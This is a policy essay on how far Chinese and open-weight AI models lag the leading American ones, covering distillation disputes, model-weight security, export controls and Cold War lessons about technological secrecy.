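The research institute Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. It resampled the test results many times to allow for chance, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This standard is generous to open models. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

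The same data support an even longer estimate. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI also found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap was worth about

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months,

with a range of 6 to 9 months. This is close to the average gap between the best Chinese and American models since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at seven months. That gap has varied between four months and 14.

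The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, uses a method from school testing. CAISI (2026) gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best American models. It estimated the ability of models and the difficulty of tasks on a single scale, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of 28 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

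The same model was only about two months behind according to DeepSeek's own tests. It scored 97 percent on a 2025 mathematics contest, where GPT-5.5 scored 100, but only 44 percent on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI works for a government that is competing with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more believable than DeepSeek's.

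Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Measurements that rely on public tests, including Epoch's index, therefore probably make open models look better than they are.

The gap in hacking ability matters especially to people who defend computer systems, because it gives them time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed ones. AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind on its cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But it matched them with closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before two closed models made unusually large advances in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3,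 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tests, so it is not clear that the gap is still shrinking.

### The argument over Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its performance led some people to think China had almost closed the AI gap with the US. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in one set of rankings and trailed only the newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up.

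Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was very good but at least four months behind, and probably six, because its benchmark results overstated how useful it was in practice. British and American government tests also found a large gap in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved about 20 times. CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was less certain than for other models because it came from that test alone.

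*China Daily*, a state newspaper, reported in October that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models had fallen to about 3 percent (China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)). This figure is hard to compare with the other estimates, because 3 percent may represent many months of work if most models already do well on a test.

All these comparisons leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best models, for safety or competitive reasons. Its database lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system announced in May 2026, as unreleased, with no score. If an American company has been using a better model internally for three months, a Chinese model that appears six months behind is really nine months behind. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or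 smaller than the measured one. The American companies probably have more to keep secret, because they have been ahead throughout and sell access to their models instead of giving them away.

### How knowledge gets out

Many of the methods behind today's models were never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of most large language models, in 2017. OpenAI was more secretive about o1, its first "reasoning" model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it did not explain the training in detail and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Anyone who used o1 could still see that such a model was possible. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open-weight model, and published its method, so others could read how to build one.

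Researchers also spread methods by moving between companies and countries. California, where several leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can sue a former employee who takes documents, but it can do little about what she remembers, such as which experiments failed.

Toner lists three known thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the company's AI chips. It was the first US conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training material to leading American AI firms. None of these cases involved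 the weights of a leading model, although a careful thief might have taken some without being noticed.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model and uses the answers as training material. Google researchers introduced an early form of the technique in 2015, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The controversy is over using it on a competitor's model without permission.

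Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that February. According to Lawfare, Google described one attempt that used 100,000 queries. In June Anthropic accused people connected with Alibaba of a larger campaign, and on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

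In a joint warning on 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, went further and described the campaigns as "industrial-scale". According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), they said the campaigns had gone on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

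China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-owned *Global Times*, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused the United States of a double standard. The ministry was right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had itself written that distillation was legitimate when a company applied it to its own models.

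It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped, because American companies can count suspicious accounts but cannot see what a Chinese developer did with the answers. Toner thinks distillation clearly gives some benefit, but doubts that it is the main reason Chinese companies follow so closely, and warns against assuming that their progress rests only on theft. Mowshowitz described Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled".

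The published numbers are also hard to interpret. If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 words long, they would total 16 billion words, less than 1 percent of the trillions used to train a leading model. But late in training, developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and good answers from a stronger model could make a big difference at that stage. The figures are therefore consistent with a modest or a large benefit, and do not establish the agencies' claim about the "core" of Chinese strategy.

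Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China could "never get ahead" because it was distilling American models. This would be a good argument if Chinese companies only distilled, but a company that also does original research could use the time it saves by distilling some abilities to get ahead on others.

Unlike theft of the weights, distillation works only on a model the rival can query, so an unreleased model is safe from it. A company can also try to block suspicious customers, but Toner points out that stricter checks will stop some honest ones too.

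### Security for model weights

The best-known standard for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It defines five levels of security by the attackers each should stop. The first should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professional hackers who spend moderate effort on a target. The third should stop criminal organisations and many dishonest employees. The fourth should stop most operations by the states that are best at hacking, and the fifth should stop those states' highest-priority operations. The RAND team thought that no AI company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would take years of work and government help.

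Their advice included keeping fewer copies of a model's weights and giving fewer people access to them. This makes research less convenient, because engineers need the weights to study and improve the model. A company that follows the advice has to decide how much delay it will accept.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, intended to withstand attackers such as criminal groups and corporate spies, but not a state specifically targeting the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised that year, recommended higher RAND security levels for models with more dangerous abilities. These recommendations were for the whole industry, so they do not show how secure Google's own models were.

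Based on recent measured gaps, a thief who stole the best released model would gain abilities that open-weight developers might offer for free within roughly four to nine months. An unreleased model would be worth more, because it is further ahead and cannot be distilled.

### Export controls on chips

A company with a good training method still needs many chips to use it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that fell just within the limits, and the department tightened the limits a year later. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

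Chinese developers seem to have trained their models with far less computing than American ones. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which is about 86 times as many, but it calls that figure speculative. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch's index, 148 and 147, though Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, six months after Grok 4. GPT-5, which scored 150, used about 11 times as much computing as Kimi K2.5, by another speculative estimate.

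Export controls were not the only cause of the shortage, since American companies also had more money to spend. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. If he was right, the controls held DeepSeek back somewhat, but Chinese models were still only months behind despite a large disadvantage in computing. Six months of general progress in training methods probably made up some of the difference, and distillation may have made up more.

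In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. He blamed both a crackdown on distillation and export controls. Because both policies were in force at once, researchers could not tell from a wider gap which one had caused it.

### Controls on the models themselves

The United States has been less consistent about controlling models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

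A year later it used export controls more drastically. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out requiring a licence. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued in October that the government had in practice created a licensing system. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement, so outsiders could not check how it chose which models to hold back.

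The review covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An American company can keep improving its model during a 30-day wait, but foreign competitors gain another month in which their customers cannot buy anything better.

China has begun to restrict its own technology too. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the controls would apply to running a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to offering it to foreigners through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most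 AI technology could still be exported freely.

Even simplified licensing would give Beijing some control over new open-weight releases. Measurements of the gap between open and closed models have depended heavily on Chinese companies publishing their best work. If Beijing stopped them from publishing it, the measured gap would grow even if Chinese researchers were catching up.

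## Which Cold War findings apply to AI

People who disagree about how secretive AI companies should be often cite the same Cold War history. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared AI companies with the early atomic scientists. He thought the companies were developing what would become the United States' most important defence secrets but protecting them only about as well as a start-up protects its software.

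### The case for Manhattan Project security

Aschenbrenner worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought companies might build it by about 2027. Its weights would then be worth almost any effort or risk to steal, because a thief could use the model to do AI research. But he considered protecting training methods more urgent, since companies were already developing the ones AGI would need. If American companies could keep those methods secret, he expected the advantage to be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

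He thought this was feasible because only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But stopping a determined state would take government help, including security clearances for researchers and guarded data centres with no outside network connection. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo, who led the RAND study of model-weight security, similarly suggests modelling AI security on the sealed buildings where American defence organisations handle their most secret material. People leave their phones outside, and few can enter more than one working area.

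Security rules would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that it is better to work at 90 percent speed and keep the results than at full speed and have everything stolen. That is true, but most real choices lie between these extremes. In the break-even model, a 10 percent slowdown that delays a rival by six months is worthwhile for five years (0.5/0.1 = 5). If it delays the rival by only two months, the benefit is gone after 20 months. His argument therefore depends on how much theft the rules would prevent.

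His main historical example is also weak. He wrote that Germany took "a decisive wrong path" towards heavy water because Fermi's graphite measurement was unpublished, but the German records do not support this.

Aschenbrenner predicted that, without much better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. By the end of that period, in mid-2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones despite using far less computing power, so their developers clearly had good training methods. Nobody has established whether they stole those methods, found them independently or read them in published papers. Theft would mean Aschenbrenner was right about the need for security, but if the Chinese developers found the methods independently, his security measures would have slowed American companies without holding back Chinese ones much.

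His proposal has gained some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warned that such a project would be hard to set up and protect. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) pointed out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months. In December 2026 VandeHei still described the companies as policing themselves.

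### Objections to the comparison

Kantrowitz's view that openness wins long rivalries still has supporters. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research. If so, secrecy would hinder American companies without benefiting them. But if China had that access and good engineers, it would probably not be months behind.

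Kantrowitz also accepted that secrecy can work in a short emergency. Aschenbrenner expected the AI race to be decided within a few years, so the two men disagree less about secrecy than they seem to. If the AI race lasts decades instead, Kantrowitz's argument for openness becomes much more relevant.

A narrower position is to guard the weights heavily and leave most research alone. People seldom defend this as a principle, but policy has often followed it. RAND's security levels and the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule both applied to weights. A company can guard a few copies of a file more easily than it can control what hundreds of researchers remember. Aschenbrenner objects that a rival with the methods can train its own weights.

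Others think the nuclear comparison itself is misleading. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. They add that a country gains enormously from having even an old, crude nuclear bomb, while the value of AI rises gradually as models improve. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

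Horowitz and Kahn were mainly criticising proposals for an international agency to stop AI from spreading, but their last point also matters for secrecy. In this respect, Soviet computing is a closer precedent for AI than the Soviet bomb. Like AI models, computers were useful in large numbers, became outdated quickly and had a huge civilian market.

### Making AI research secret from creation

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether Congress could make dangerous AI research "born secret", as the Atomic Energy Act did for nuclear weapons information. Government agencies would decide which kinds of research to classify, and researchers could publish only what the government had released.

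The Atomic Energy Act covers AI only where a model deals with nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that if people can extract a bomb design from an open-weight model, the weights themselves may be Restricted Data. A company with a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. A design might still be secret even if the model had put it together from public sources. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. The government last used its power over privately produced nuclear information in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021), which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

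Classifying training methods would require a new law. Mark and Scher find that no agency has the authority to do it, and that courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise such a far-reaching policy.

The law would then have to survive the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts almost never let the government block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The judge in the *Progressive* case thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test, but the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

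Mark and Scher think the government would need hard evidence of danger, which it had for nuclear weapons but not for AI. Even the encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 might not be enough, because a publisher's lawyer would quote the government's own reassuring statement about them.

The government could probably restrict the publication of a model's weights more easily than that of training algorithms. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand that he get a licence to publish an encryption program. A court ruled that his code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would probably protect training algorithms too. But people don't read the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to learn each other's ideas, so the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. The government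 would therefore have less legal power to restrict algorithms, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent secrets to protect.

A new agency might also be too slow. Mark and Scher list steps, totaling 268 days, that it would normally have to complete before it could send companies a standard questionnaire. That is almost nine months, about as long as the largest recent estimates of the American lead. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from such procedures.

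Secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a researcher can test an AI idea without uranium or a reactor. Prosecuting someone for a leak can also reveal more secrets in court, which is why American officials often deal with leaks privately.

The government can avoid many of these problems by asking companies to keep quiet. A company that agrees has little reason to sue, so no court has to decide whether the government could have forced it to. This has apparently worked for cryptography research, but it depends on a few companies cooperating, and university researchers can still publish.

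The Act's history also offers an argument for less secrecy. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) praises the 1954 revision for letting private companies develop nuclear technology under clear federal rules. AI companies already own their technology and sell it widely, so they don't need a law to let them enter the field. A law modelled on the 1946 version could force them to stop work they are already doing.

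### A stolen bomb design and a stolen model

After stealing a bomb design, the Soviet Union still needed uranium, reactors and hundreds of thousands of workers to build a bomb. The stolen weights of an AI model are much closer to a finished product than that design was.

| | Bomb design | AI training method | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief still needs | Uranium or plutonium, factories and skilled workers | Chips, data and skilled engineers | Chips and software to run the model |
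| Time before the thief can use it | Years | Weeks to months | Perhaps days |
| How long it stays useful | Decades | Until a better method replaces it | Until the thief has an equally good model |
| Help in building the next version | Some | A lot | Little, unless the model can do research |

The historian Alex Wellerstein similarly said in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) that written information is rarely enough to build a technology, but the code of a computer virus *is* the technology. The closest large Cold War example is IBM's operating system. Soviet programmers could use it at once, but they did not learn from it how to produce IBM's next one.

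The benefit of a stolen model fades over time. Suppose a leading company finishes a better model every three months and a rival reaches each level seven months later. If the rival steals the newest weights, it catches up that day. Three months later, the leader has a better model and the rival is three months behind. Seven months after the theft, the rival's own research has produced a model as good as the stolen one, which is then no longer much use. A spy who can send every new model is therefore worth far more than one who steals a single model.

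The result changes if the stolen model can speed up AI research. If it makes the rival's research 20 percent faster for those seven months, the rival gains about six weeks (7 × 0.2 = 1.4 months). If the model doubles the rival's speed, the rival gains seven months, as much as the original gap. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of such a model. It would be more like the machine tools and chip testers the Soviet Union collected, which helped it make other things, than like a copied bomber.

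A country that steals a model still needs chips to run it. With a tenth as many suitable chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, which limits how widely people can use the model and how much research the model can do.

### Testing the Cold War lessons

**Secrets last one to five years.** The 1970 task force's estimate assumed that a rival needed spies or its own research to learn a secret. AI secrets also spread when researchers change employers, compare notes and try one another's products. DeepSeek took about four months to release a model comparable to OpenAI's o1, so many training methods probably stay secret for less than a year. Some may stay secret as long as differential cryptanalysis did, but few outsiders were looking for that, and thousands of people are now looking for better ways to train AI. Nobody will rediscover a model's exact weights, so they can stay secret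 as long as the security holds, but they lose their value once a rival has trained an equally good model.

The advice to **protect designs and production, not research,** works best when research results take a long time to become products. In AI, a company may be able to use a new idea in its next training run. In 1982 the Corson panel allowed for restrictions on university research in fast-moving fields like this, but only if no other country offered the technology without similar controls. Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so most academic AI research would not meet that condition, though an unpublished method that only one American company knows might.

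**Spies can save a capable rival years**, provided the rival can use what they send and is held back by a lack of information. Chinese AI companies clearly meet the first condition but may not meet the second. If AI progress comes mostly from using more chips, a stolen method helps less, just as a bomb design could not supply plutonium. Theft also can't directly save a rival more time than the rival is behind. With a gap of four to nine months between released models, it would probably save months, though it could save more if the spies reach better unreleased models.

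**Copying does not always keep a country behind.** Soviet chipmakers depended on American designs and stayed behind, but Soviet rocket engineers copied the V-2 and then launched the first satellite on a rocket of their own. Chinese AI companies are more like the rocket engineers, because they do original research as well as training on American models' answers. American companies can slow them down by blocking that training, but should not count on it to stay ahead.

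**Controls on equipment last longer than controls on knowledge.** This lesson seems to apply to AI better than the others, at least for now. It depends on having few suppliers of something that is hard to make. Horowitz and Kahn note that TSMC, the dominant maker of advanced chips, relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. CoCom never had such a strong position in machine tools. But smugglers have got advanced chips into China, Chinese companies can learn to make better ones, and more efficient training reduces the number a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn expect export controls to delay the spread of AI, not stop it. Controls on published training methods would probably delay it much less, as the failure to contain encryption software suggests.

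**Secrecy hides faults from the owner when nobody outside the project can test the work.** Customers and outside researchers test released AI models constantly, so a company soon hears if its model writes bad software. Models that a company uses only internally don't get this scrutiny. Even with released models, customers are less likely to notice a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, or to complain about a dangerous ability they have no reason to use.

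### A one-year secret in a six-month race

Suppose a company makes a discovery that spies would need a year to steal. If a rival would make the same discovery on its own in six months, keeping it secret for a year delays the rival by only six months:

useful life of a secret = the shorter of (time until it leaks, time until a rival finds it).

The United States was four years ahead with the atomic bomb, so a discovery kept secret for one year could become known long before the lead ended. If a developer's lead in AI is six months, a foreign rival will often make the same discovery before the year is over. For the rest of the year, secrecy mainly keeps the discovery from others in the developer's own country, including universities, smaller companies and safety researchers.

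Secrecy can be useful even when a lead is short. If rivals could not find a discovery themselves and all further progress depended on it, keeping it secret for a year could stretch a six-month lead to 18 months. The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how hard a discovery is to repeat, and the people guarding it may be bad judges of that. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that people inside the nuclear secrecy system have little experience looking at what outsiders know, and often can't tell a real secret from something that is on Wikipedia.

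The shortest secrecy period the task force normally wanted was one year, which would usually be too long for an ordinary AI training method. A sensible system would review such secrets every few months. That would be a lot of work for a slow agency, such as the one that needed 268 days to approve a questionnaire.

### Safety is a separate question

A country could stay ahead in AI and still suffer badly from faulty models or from people who misuse the technology. Secrecy can make the harm from faulty models worse by keeping outsiders from checking a developer's claims. Wellerstein thinks secrecy contributed to the enormous size of the American nuclear stockpile, because most people did not know how large it had become and so could not object.

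The American government's secrecy about its own AI tests raises the same problem. In August 2026 a Semafor writer noted that governments don't approve medicines by secret methods, but suspected that officials had not yet worked out much worth hiding. By December VandeHei was comparing the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and reporting that the NSA had privately rejected or pulled back some models.

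A company can have its model checked without publishing the weights, by letting independent experts test it on the company's computers and publish their conclusions. This is much better than having no outside check, although a few approved experts will miss some things that thousands of strangers would find.

Publishing the weights creates a different danger. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mainly feared each other, and each could threaten to retaliate. A private citizen who read about bomb design still lacked the plutonium to build a bomb. But anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model, including criminals and terrorists whom a government may not be able to identify, let alone deter.

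The size of this danger depends on what the model can do. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI would help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. The danger from hacking is easier to see, because a program that breaks into computers needs no laboratory or rare materials. Kantrowitz argued for openness in competition between countries, so he did not have to weigh this kind of misuse.

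In an arms race, a country usually loses if its rival learns to build a better weapon, but both countries may benefit if a rival learns how to stop its AI models from behaving dangerously. This is a good reason to publish most safety findings, even when a company keeps its training methods secret. The main exceptions are findings that explain how to exploit a weakness nobody has fixed.

Aschenbrenner argued that secrecy could also improve safety by preserving a lead. He thought a country one or two years ahead could devote an extra six months to safety research, while one only a month or two ahead would feel forced to rush. The present gap is somewhere in between. A long lead gives a company time to be careful, but the company may use that time to get further ahead instead. A rival far behind may also skip safety tests to catch up. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a matter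 of national security makes the dangerous race he fears more likely. That could be true even if he is right about the threat from spies.

### When secrecy is justified

In his 2021 book *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein advised scientists in other fields to think hard before adopting secrecy. He thought information might be a suitable candidate if it met all of these conditions:

- Other people are unlikely to discover it independently.
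- Its possible harms are large compared with its possible benefits.
- Somebody can control it effectively.

The table applies his conditions to four kinds of AI information. The answers are rough judgments, and some would change with the model or discovery.

| Information | Unlikely that others will find it? | Harm large compared with benefit? | Possible to control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very capable model | Yes, but others may train an equally good one | Depends on its abilities and on who has it | Probably against criminals, less so against leading states |
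| Ordinary training methods | Usually not | Usually not | Not for long, because researchers change jobs |
| Unfixed weaknesses in widely used encryption | Uncertain, since two companies found some separately | Yes, until people replace the encryption | For a while, if few people know |
| Results of safety tests | Often not | Usually not | Yes, but with little reason to |

Given these answers, there is a good case for guarding the weights of the most dangerous models, a temporary case for hiding weaknesses in encryption, and a poor case for classifying ordinary training methods. But Wellerstein's conditions don't include staying ahead of a rival, so a government that cared mainly about its lead might reasonably protect a few unusually important methods as well.

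The conditions also leave open how long the secrecy should last. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the best argument for nuclear secrecy is that it may slow other countries down and give diplomats more time. He also saw sense in caution, since officials can publish a secret later but can't take it back once they have. In practice, they often don't publish it. Wellerstein warned in his book that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". He thinks roughly three people wrote the Restricted Data clause in the 1940s, and it is still the law.
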